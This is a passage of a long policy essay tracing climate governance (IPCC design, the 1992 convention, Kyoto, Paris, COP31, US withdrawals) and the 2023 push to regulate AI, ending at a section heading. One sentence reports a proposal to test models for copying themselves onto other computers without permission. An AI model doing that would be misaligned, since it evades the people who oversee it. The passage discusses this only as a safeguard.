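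The same statement called on governments to revise the Montreal Protocol in 1990 to eliminate nearly all the main CFCs by 2000. Governments did so on schedule, and two years later they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Carbon dioxide emissions, however, were about a third higher in 2005 than in 1988. The statement made demands on both, but in 1988 only CFCs were covered by a treaty with a procedure for tightening its limits and made by an industry that had begun to look for substitutes.

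In December the UN General Assembly took up the subject at Malta's request and adopted *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988) without a vote. The resolution expressed concern that human activities could change the climate, with severe economic and social consequences. It asked UNEP and the WMO, working through the IPCC, to review the science and possible responses, and to suggest what a climate treaty might contain.

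### Why governments wanted a panel of governments

In 1986 American officials disagreed over a letter from Tolba urging the United States to act. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. Agrawala suspects it also resented Villach for competing with its own study for the same scientists. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and action expensive. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first.

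They compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This gave the Department of Energy its official experts and the White House more time. It also involved other governments, as treaty supporters wanted. Some American officials also wanted to stop Tolba from running climate policy as he had run the ozone talks, so they proposed that UNEP share the panel with the WMO. The WMO's executive council approved the idea in mid-1987, and its head wrote to governments in March 1988 to ask whether they wanted to join.

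Agrawala uses this sequence to reject the common story that the 1987 workshops led to the Toronto conference, which in turn led to the IPCC. A declaration kept by the G8 Research Group supports him. In it, the leaders of seven rich democracies backed an intergovernmental climate panel the week before the conference. The summer's alarm may still have raised interest in the panel, and Malta's proposal gave it more work.

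In *Origin and Design*, a chapter in a recent book about the IPCC, Skodvin calls the choice to involve governments so closely "novel and risky", because no earlier scientific assessment on this scale had done so. She thinks the United States probably wanted more control over any decision to cut emissions. It chaired the working group on responses and reportedly used the position to argue that no urgent action was needed. A survey of research on climate governance from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, also describes a wish to "reassert governmental control" over the scientists.

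But there was a good argument for the design. Bolin, who became the first chairman, told the climate scientist Stephen Schneider that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own people had played no part. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, attended the first session in 1988. By 1995 the number was 98. The UN's newer scientific panels on nuclear war and AI are made up of individual experts, so they don't have to negotiate with governments, but governments have less reason to feel responsible for the findings.

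### How a report is made

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its three working groups review published research on the physical science of climate change, on its effects and how to adapt to them, and on ways to cut emissions. The rules for preparing reports were loose at first, and governments tightened them in 1993 after industry lobbyists began to examine the reports closely. Reports now go through these main stages:

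1. **Outline.** Experts propose the chapters, and all the member governments have to agree on them.
2. **Authors.** Governments and international organisations nominate scientists, and the panel's elected officers choose among them. Authors work unpaid, usually for two or three years.
3. **Expert review.** Outside specialists comment on the first draft. For the 1995 report on impacts, each chapter had between 20 and 60 expert reviewers.
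4. **Government review.** Governments and experts comment on a second draft. Separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments.
5. **Approval.** Delegates and authors meet for a week or more and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. Every government present has to accept each sentence, but the authors can refuse a change that their chapters do not support.

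Governments accept the long chapters as a whole and do not edit them line by line. The summary, which is the part most ministers and journalists read, is therefore the most exposed to politics. Small island states usually want it to sound more urgent, while oil exporters want more about uncertainty. Agrawala, who had worked for the IPCC, quotes a British diplomat who said the 1990 session ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium.

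### The price of a life

The IPCC's worst early dispute was over the monetary value of a life. For its second assessment, economists tried to estimate the cost of the damage from climate change, including deaths. They valued a life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. The figures differed because economists often infer the value of a life from what people will pay to reduce a risk, and richer people can pay more. But this meant that ten deaths in a poor country counted as much as one in a rich country, and that damage concentrated in poor countries appeared less costly.

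In July 1995 governments refused to approve the working group's report, the first time this had happened at the IPCC. That October they approved a summary acknowledging that there was no consensus on how to value lives. Agrawala blames the peer review process, because authors could largely choose which comments to act on and nobody outside the chapter made its authors address the criticism. The IPCC later added review editors, who partly fix this problem.

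In this case the diplomats had a point, because economic data could not settle whether to count lives that way. Critics of line-by-line approval usually object that it lets diplomats dilute scientists' accurate findings, but this dispute was about a value judgment.

### What approval gains and what it costs

A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily call it somebody else's opinion when negotiations begin. Approval therefore leaves less to argue about, though it does not legally oblige the government to cut emissions. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the talks on the 1992 climate treaty, told Agrawala that agreement would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. Ripert was not entirely detached, because he had chaired the panel's committee on developing countries, though Agrawala treats him as having no stake in the panel.

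The IPCC's influence on governments is also fairly weak. In October 2018 they approved its report on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" it.

The complaint that the reports are too cautious has some support. Hansen declared in 1988 that the greenhouse effect had been detected, but in its first report, in 1990, the IPCC expected unequivocal detection to take another decade or more. It found "a discernible human influence" in 1995 and did not call human influence on the climate unequivocal until 2021. Much of the delay was probably ordinary scientific caution, since many scientists in 1988 also thought Hansen had gone too far. The chief American negotiator was still able to use the carefully qualified 1995 finding to argue for binding cuts.

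Reviewers can apply pressure before the diplomats meet. During the second assessment, American industry groups submitted identical comments through individual experts, lobbying organisations and the US government's review, which made a minority view look more common than it was. Agrawala suggested that approval by a large majority of governments, rather than all of them, should be enough to pass a summary. Governments never adopted the idea, so a few of them can still delay approval.

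### The IPCC in 2026

The IPCC easily passes the ten-year test. It has completed six full assessments, and governments still use them to set targets and plan for floods and heat. But its members cannot agree on when to publish the next one. Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026) reports that a session in Addis Ababa ended in October without a timetable or a budget. Robert Vautard, who helps lead the work on physical science, says such timetables used to take minutes to approve.

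The disagreement is over whether all three reports should be ready by November 2028, when governments will hold a summit to review progress under the Paris climate agreement. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under discussion.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
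| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several others want the last two reports in 2029. European and small island countries suspect the oil producers among them of trying to keep unwelcome findings away from the summit. Some earlier evidence supports this suspicion. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) quotes an IPCC vice-chair, Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, who complained that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" in working documents.

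The case for more time is partly a pretext, but it also has legitimate grounds. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) quotes the representative of Kenya, which has no oil exports to protect, as saying that a rushed process would shut out scientists from poorer countries. The IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025. The technical part of the Paris review ends in June 2028, and only the report on physical science would be finished by then under any of the four timetables. The other two reports could still reach ministers before the summit under the first and fourth timetables.

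The IPCC is also short of money. The United States, which had proposed its intergovernmental design and was its biggest funder, left in January 2026. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) describes a November open letter in which scientists working on the new reports warned about the funding and the dates. The IPCC's chair asked governments to keep 1 to 3 December free for an online session on both.

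## The climate convention and the stalled attempt to bind emissions

A government could help run the IPCC without cutting its emissions. Campaigners, small island states and several European governments wanted a treaty that would turn a goal like Toronto's 20 per cent cut into law. They got a treaty in 1992, and it is still in force. Some rich countries had binding emissions limits from 2008, but no country has one under the UN climate treaties today.

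### From Noordwijk to Rio

In November 1989 ministers and officials from more than sixty countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. The Dutch hosts wanted industrial countries to promise that their carbon dioxide emissions would stop rising by 2000. Most European governments were willing, but the United States refused, and Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union sided with it. William Reilly, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, had wanted to support a target. John Sununu, President Bush's chief of staff, distrusted the climate models and got his way. The final declaration recorded only that "many industrialized nations" thought emissions should stabilise by 2000.

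Even a unanimous declaration at Noordwijk would not have bound anyone. The General Assembly opened formal treaty talks in December 1990, and negotiators met for the first time two months later, near Washington. The European Community had just promised to return its carbon dioxide emissions to their 1990 level by 2000 and wanted the treaty to require the same of other rich countries. The United States rejected "targets and timetables", and oil exporters wanted the weakest possible treaty. China, India and other developing countries argued that rich countries had caused the problem, so they should act first and help pay for other countries to act.

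Bush had a strong bargaining position because he had not said whether he would attend the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. A climate treaty without the world's largest emitter would have been worth little. In late April the British environment secretary, Michael Howard, went to Washington to work out wording Bush could accept. Negotiators adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York on 9 May, and more than 150 countries signed it at Rio. The US Senate approved it by 92 votes to 0, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, and the United States became the first industrialised country to ratify it.

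### An aim rather than a target

The convention's objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the air at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". Its text does not define "dangerous" or give a level. Members have these main duties:

- Every country must count its emissions, publish the results and have a national programme for dealing with climate change.
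- Rich countries must also adopt policies to limit their emissions, and report in detail on those policies and the emissions they expect.
- The richest must pay for poorer countries' reports and contribute to the cost of their other measures.

The treaty put the date and the level of the European target in separate paragraphs. In the first, the parties recognise that a return to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the 1990s would help. The second requires rich countries to report on their policies "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels". Because the duty is to report, a government could adopt some policies, report them on time and miss the 1990 level by a wide margin without breaking the treaty. The United States did roughly that, and by 2000 its emissions were about 15 per cent above 1990.

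Both sides understood that the wording let European ministers tell voters the treaty mentioned 1990 levels and let Bush say it contained no binding limit. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also recorded that any later agreement with binding targets would have to come back to the Senate.

The members could not easily strengthen the convention afterwards. Unlike the members of the Montreal Protocol, they never agreed on a voting rule, largely because oil exporters opposed majority decisions. Their rules of procedure have therefore remained a draft since the 1990s, and they decide nearly everything by consensus.

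### How Kyoto was supposed to work

By 1995 many rich countries were clearly going to miss the aim, and the members agreed to negotiate binding limits for rich countries only. The negotiations produced the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997.

1. **The target.** Each rich country negotiated its own limit for 2008 to 2012. Together they came to about 5 per cent below 1990. The European Union accepted an 8 per cent cut, the United States 7 per cent, and Canada and Japan 6 per cent each. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could go 8 per cent above. Suppose that our country's target is a 6 per cent cut.
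2. **The allowance.** It may emit 94 million tonnes a year, or 470 million over the five years. A bad year does not matter if a better one makes up for it.
3. **Trading.** If it goes on emitting 100 million tonnes a year, it will need 30 million tonnes more than it has. It can buy them from a country with allowances to spare, or earn credits by paying for projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, including in developing countries.
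4. **The penalty.** If it does neither, it loses the missing 30 million tonnes from its next allowance plus another 30 per cent, so 39 million in all. It also may not sell allowances in the meantime.

The trading made economic sense, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. But it also created bad incentives, and a few chemical factories in China and India earned more from destroying a waste gas, HFC-23, than from selling the refrigerant whose production created it.

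A worse flaw was that the penalty reduced a future allowance whose size the offender would help negotiate. A government that disliked the result could leave the treaty or refuse a new target. Kyoto's text also required a formal amendment for binding penalties, but governments adopted theirs by an ordinary decision, so it was doubtful whether even this mild punishment was legally binding.

### The Senate votes 95 to 0

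On 25 July 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It said that the United States should not sign any climate treaty that bound rich countries without also requiring developing countries to limit or reduce their emissions in the same period. It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy.

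The resolution was not law, but ratifying a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators who vote. American negotiators in Kyoto then accepted an agreement without targets for developing countries. President Clinton signed it in 1998 and never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Carbon Brief attributes the domestic opposition mainly to the exemption for large developing countries such as China and India.

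The senators had reason to worry about emissions from developing countries, since China overtook the United States as the largest emitter about a decade later. But the developing countries also had a reasonable objection about fairness. The United States alone has produced nearly a quarter of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since 1850, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). No treaty could have satisfied the Senate as well as India and China.

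### Canada leaves and the others comply

The Kyoto Protocol took effect in February 2005, after Russia ratified it. Russian industry had collapsed since 1990, so an emissions target at the 1990 level left the country with a huge surplus of allowances.

Canada had ratified the protocol but did little to reach its target of 6 per cent below 1990 emissions. By 2010 its emissions were more than 17 per cent above the 1990 level. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and said buying enough credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the five-year period, and Canada never paid a penalty.

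The 36 countries that took part to the end all met their targets. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that only nine of them had emitted more than their original allowance and needed trading to cover the excess. On paper this is one of the best compliance records of any environmental treaty, but much of it came from the collapse of Eastern European industry and the 2008 recession, and some emissions moved abroad. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that Kyoto had lowered emissions inside the countries with targets by about 7 per cent, but that these countries imported more carbon-intensive goods, so the emissions caused by their consumption did not fall.

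World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by more than 40 per cent between 1997 and 2012. Governments agreed on a second round of Kyoto targets, for 2013 to 2020, but Japan and Russia took none, and ratification was so slow that the targets became law only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period. Kyoto therefore failed the ten-year test as a way to bind emissions, because in February 2015, ten years after it took effect, none of its targets was legally in force.

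### Copenhagen

More than a hundred leaders went to Copenhagen in December 2009, many of them hoping for a treaty that would cover the United States and China as well. They did not get one because developing countries still wanted to keep Kyoto, which bound only rich countries, while rich countries wanted one agreement for everybody. On the last evening President Obama agreed on a short text with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Several governments that had not been at that meeting, including those of Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela, refused to accept the text, and the conference "took note" of it without adopting it.

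The Copenhagen Accord had no legal force, but its provisions largely lasted. It set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and included a promise that rich countries would raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020, a target they first met in 2022. It also invited each government to state what it was prepared to do. Within about a year, countries responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the world's emissions had done so, including China, India and the United States, none of which had a target under Kyoto.

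### Paris turns the method round

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 made this procedure permanent. Kyoto's negotiators had bargained over each country's emissions target, but under Paris each government sets its own. The goal is to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Governments must submit a new pledge every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go further than the last.

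| | Convention, 1992 | Kyoto, 1997 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who limits emissions | Rich countries, by policies they choose | Rich countries | Every country |
| The number | An aim of returning to 1990 levels | Negotiated for each country | Chosen by each country |
| What is binding | Adopting policies and reporting | Meeting the number | Submitting a pledge, taking steps towards it and reporting |
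| What follows a miss | Nothing | A smaller allowance next time | Questions from a "non-punitive" committee |

American law shaped the wording again. The final draft of the Paris Agreement said that rich countries "shall" take the lead with targets covering their whole economies. American officials noticed that this could create a binding duty, which would need Senate approval. The organisers changed "shall" to "should" and described the change as correcting a mistake. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School told Carbon Brief that Obama did not consider Paris a treaty that needed Senate approval, because it put no binding obligations on the United States. Obama could therefore join on his own authority, which also meant that his successor could withdraw without the Senate.

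Only the Paris Agreement's method has brought China, India and the United States into the same scheme, although the United States did not stay. The agreement is easy to dismiss because each government decides for itself how much to pledge, but its designers hoped that publishing the pledges side by side would embarrass governments into improving them.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, has since interpreted the Paris Agreement as imposing stricter duties than most governments had expected. Pacific island students started a campaign for a ruling, Vanuatu took it up, and the General Assembly put the question to the court. In an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the judges unanimously held that a country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition and that its government must make a serious effort to achieve it. They also found that all countries have a duty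 to prevent significant harm to the climate under customary law, which applies whether or not they have joined a treaty. A country that breaches this duty may owe compensation.

The opinion is not binding. Neither China nor the United States accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so other countries would struggle to sue either one there over emissions. National courts are more likely to use the opinion, since they can give orders to their own governments.

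### Emissions and expected warming since 1990

In 1990 the world emitted just under 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, about two thirds more. That would be 0.4 per cent less than in 2025, but Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so a fall is not certain. Global Carbon Budget's researchers think the conflict with Iran caused much of the drop in oil use. They expect total emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

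The longer trend is more encouraging. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent in the decade before.

Forecasts of warming have come down too. In 2014 the IPCC expected 3.7 to 4.8°C by 2100 if governments did nothing more, and around the time of the Paris conference UNEP expected 3 to 3.5°C. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP's latest figure is 2.8°C on current policies. Warming would reach 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges and continue with similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero promises. The older figures rest on different methods and assumptions, so the comparison is only approximate, but expected warming has probably fallen by at least half a degree.

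UNEP's forecast based on pledges was lower in 2025, at 2.3 to 2.5°C. The forecast's co-author Anne Olhoff attributed the rise since then to the American exit from Paris and to upward revisions to past emissions, in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. Part of the rise is an accounting change, because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge, which Washington was no longer trying to keep. The rise also shows how much such a forecast depends on governments that can change their minds.

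### Whether the convention deserves any credit

Critics argue that the convention has outlived its purpose. Governments created it to stop greenhouse gases from building up, but after more than thirty years of annual conferences, the gases are building up faster than when the conferences began. UNEP now considers it too late to limit warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot. The economist William Nordhaus has argued that voluntary treaties cannot do much better, because a country pays the whole cost of its own cuts and gets only a small part of the benefit. He would replace them with a "climate club" whose members charge tariffs on imports from countries outside it. The European Union has taken a step in that direction with a levy on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, and many developing countries object to it.

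Defenders of the convention object to comparing emissions with their 1990 level, because the convention never required China or India to cut anything and most of the growth since then has come from developing countries. They say the fair comparison is with a world that had no convention, although nobody can observe such a world.

They can point to the drop in expected warming instead. According to UNEP's summary of its 2026 report, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since Paris, fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago, and climate policies have had real effects on emissions. This is good evidence for the policies but weaker evidence for the treaties, because solar panels became cheap largely through German subsidies that began long before Paris and Chinese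 manufacturing for export. Chinese construction also slowed after 2015, and would have slowed without any pledge.

The convention's reporting is easier to defend. William Lamb of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research told Carbon Brief that national inventories still matter even though scientists often use data from other sources. Carbon dioxide from energy is fairly easy to estimate from fuel statistics, but emissions from farming and forests are much harder for outsiders to estimate. Without the inventories, other governments would struggle to tell whether a country had kept its pledge.

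Finance is a more mixed case. The fund that pays poorer countries for damage from climate change has received 176 requests from 119 countries, worth $2.8 billion in total, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. The requests show that poor countries find the fund worth applying to, although the $2.8 billion requested would not cover the damage from one large hurricane.

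On balance, the convention passes the ten-year test for assessing and advising, because governments still use it to report, pay and make pledges. Its five-year deadlines probably also led some governments to adopt policies sooner than they otherwise would have. But the convention has not produced the lasting limits on emissions that campaigners asked for in 1989.

### Antalya, November 2026

The latest annual conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November, two days late and without its main agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the text should repeat a 2023 commitment to "transition away" from fossil fuels. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels but kept a reference to carbon capture, which opponents feared would give producers an excuse to keep producing. Copenhagen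 was the last UN climate conference to end without a deal, according to Centrum.cz's *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen přinesla*.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, an account from the campaign group Third World Network, accuse the European Union of threatening to walk out, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text even though it was weak on finance. But Panama and the Marshall Islands also objected, and they had little reason to protect rich countries.

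Governments still agreed on 36 other agenda items, according to a count by the Turkish presidency reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. One of these agreements moves the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change, from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. The fund is one of the few working parts of Kyoto, and it will now continue after the protocol's emissions targets. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that about 80 countries also signed up to a voluntary goal for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the energy consumers use by 2035.

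The parties could not agree on what future pledges should contain or how the convention should make decisions. Changing the consensus rule itself required a consensus, which they did not reach. The draft rules of procedure automatically place the subject on the agenda for next year's conference in Ethiopia.

### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It first left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021 under President Biden, who promised to cut emissions by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035. President Trump gave notice again in January 2025. On 7 January 2026 he ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, including the convention and the IPCC. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defines leaving a UN body as ending participation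 or funding "to the extent permitted by law". Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the organisations wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty. No other country has announced that it would leave the convention.

| | American position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Signed in 1998, never ratified |
| Paris Agreement | Out since 27 January 2026 |
| Climate convention | Gave notice on 27 February 2026, and remains a member until 27 February 2027 |
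| IPCC | No longer takes part, but can return simply by doing so |

The UN's formal notice, *United States of America* (2026), gives the dates for the convention. The United States has a legal duty to report its emissions until February, but it failed to do so in 2025. It had also stopped paying its share of the convention's core budget, about 22 per cent, which Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover. The IPCC has no withdrawal procedure, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part.

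Several experts told Carbon Brief in January that the formal American exit would change little, since the Americans had already stopped attending. Joanna Depledge, who studies the negotiations at Cambridge, said it would have been a serious threat ten years earlier, but that "in a way, the climate treaties have already done their job". Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator who helped to design the Paris Agreement, was more concerned, because the United States had often brokered compromises. The failure at Antalya is consistent with her warning, though the Copenhagen talks failed with an American president present. The United States can also obstruct climate agreements from outside the convention. In 2025 it threatened governments with tariffs and their negotiators with visa restrictions if they supported a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and the governments postponed the plan.

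It is unsettled whether Trump can take the United States out of the convention without the Senate, because the Constitution sets out how to join a treaty but not how to leave one. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide a similar case. Biniaz says that presidents have left treaties on their own authority and that most lawyers accept this.

Lawyers disagree more about how the United States could rejoin the convention. Jean Galbraith of the University of Pennsylvania argues that the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, so a future president could rejoin within 90 days, but no court has tested her argument. Depledge thinks the Senate would have to vote again, and that a two-thirds majority would be very hard to win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) points out that only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. If Galbraith is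 right, a president could rejoin both within months.

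## The alarm about AI in 2023 and what it set up

In 2023 only a handful of companies could train the most powerful AI systems, and the heads of several publicly called for government regulation. By the end of 2024 neither the United States nor Europe had a pause or a licensing system, even though these conditions should have made either one easier to arrange than a climate treaty. They did have institutes that tested AI models, an international report on the risks, and a European law first drafted in 2021.

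### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large amount of text, so it can answer questions, write essays and produce computer code. Researchers had used similar models for years, but anybody could try this one free. By one estimate, it had 100 million users within two months. Fortune (2023) describes how teachers' panic about cheating on homework grew into wider worries about falsehoods, copyright and jobs.

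On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a practice bar exam, where the previous model had scored in the bottom tenth. Microsoft and Google were rushing out rival products, and nobody could predict with much confidence what the next model would be able to do. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies these systems, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

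People were frightened by a product that worked better than they expected, not by an accident. This is why the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) calls ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing on AI on 16 May that the Senate could not have held it a year earlier, because the public had not yet heard of the technology. By November, ministers from 28 countries were discussing AI at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War.

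### The pause letter

The first big public demand came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

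The proposed halt was narrower than headlines suggested. Companies could have gone on selling GPT-4, improving it and training smaller models. During the six months, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules strict enough to make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard for a technology its makers did not fully understand. Unlike the biologists of 1974, the signatories had not arranged a meeting at which the halt would end. They wanted the pause to be verifiable but did not explain in the letter how anyone would check.

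The letter also contains a longer list of demands that got much less attention. They include new AI regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large stocks of computing power, auditing, labels for AI-generated material, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

The organisers were conscious of the atomic scientists' example. *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), the institute's newsletter that month, recommended the Franck Report and Szilard's 1945 petition.

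No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May that his company was not yet training GPT-4's successor and did not plan to start within six months, but he did not commit to a pause. Google said the same month that it was training a new model called Gemini. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories of the letter calling for a pause, announced his own AI company in July.

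### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

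DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might make it easier. Keeping the statement short also meant naming no policy, so someone who wanted an immediate halt and someone about to train a bigger model could both sign it. Without a named policy, it is hard to say whether the demand succeeded.

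### A licence at home and inspectors abroad

Altman made the most specific proposals at the Senate hearing (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves onto other computers without permission. Independent auditors would check the results.

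Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, and an agency that could recall a product. But Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She thought existing regulators should police particular uses of AI, such as those affecting elections, and that building an agency would slow work on "real risks right now".

Altman was the leading advocate of the large new licensing agency that Congress was considering, but he then weakened the case for creating it soon. When Senator Mazie Hirono questioned the need for licences, he agreed that the models available then did not require them. He said licences would matter as companies approached artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

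Six days later, Altman and two colleagues wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would "eventually" need something like the IAEA, the international nuclear inspection agency, for AI projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. This body would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies released them. The last power goes further than anything the IAEA can do. They also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily first, and individual countries could then put it into law.

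### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. The announcement, available in AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight pledges. The companies would test models before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks. They would guard their model weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a model. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems could and could not do, and study the effects on society. The eighth pledge was to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

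The pledges had no legal force. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that they did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as "an important bridge to government action".

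Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and for sharing good practice and information about risks. Unlike INPO, which sends inspectors into nuclear plants, the Forum has none to send into its members' laboratories. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) limits membership to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, a definition that, read literally, excludes every existing model.

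That autumn the Forum appointed its first executive director, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* also introduced a fund of just over $10 million for independent researchers, mainly to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. The four companies and several philanthropists paid for it. The fund was about a thousandth of the roughly $10 billion that Microsoft had reportedly agreed in January to invest in OpenAI.

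### The American executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its strongest provision required companies to tell the government about their plans to train very large models, their measures to protect the model weights, and the results of their safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). The provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

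Until officials set a replacement threshold, the duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that size would take about twelve days at full capacity, and several weeks in practice, to reach 10²⁶ operations. By most estimates, training GPT-4 had taken well under half the threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

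Biden's order required companies to report test results to the government, but they could still release a model that had tested badly. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to set up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, and called for rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models.

Congress passed no law on the most powerful models in 2023 or 2024. Senator Dick Durbin had admitted at the May 2023 hearing that the Senate was designed to slow things down. The reporting duty therefore rested on an executive order, which a president could withdraw. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

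### The summits and the two institutes

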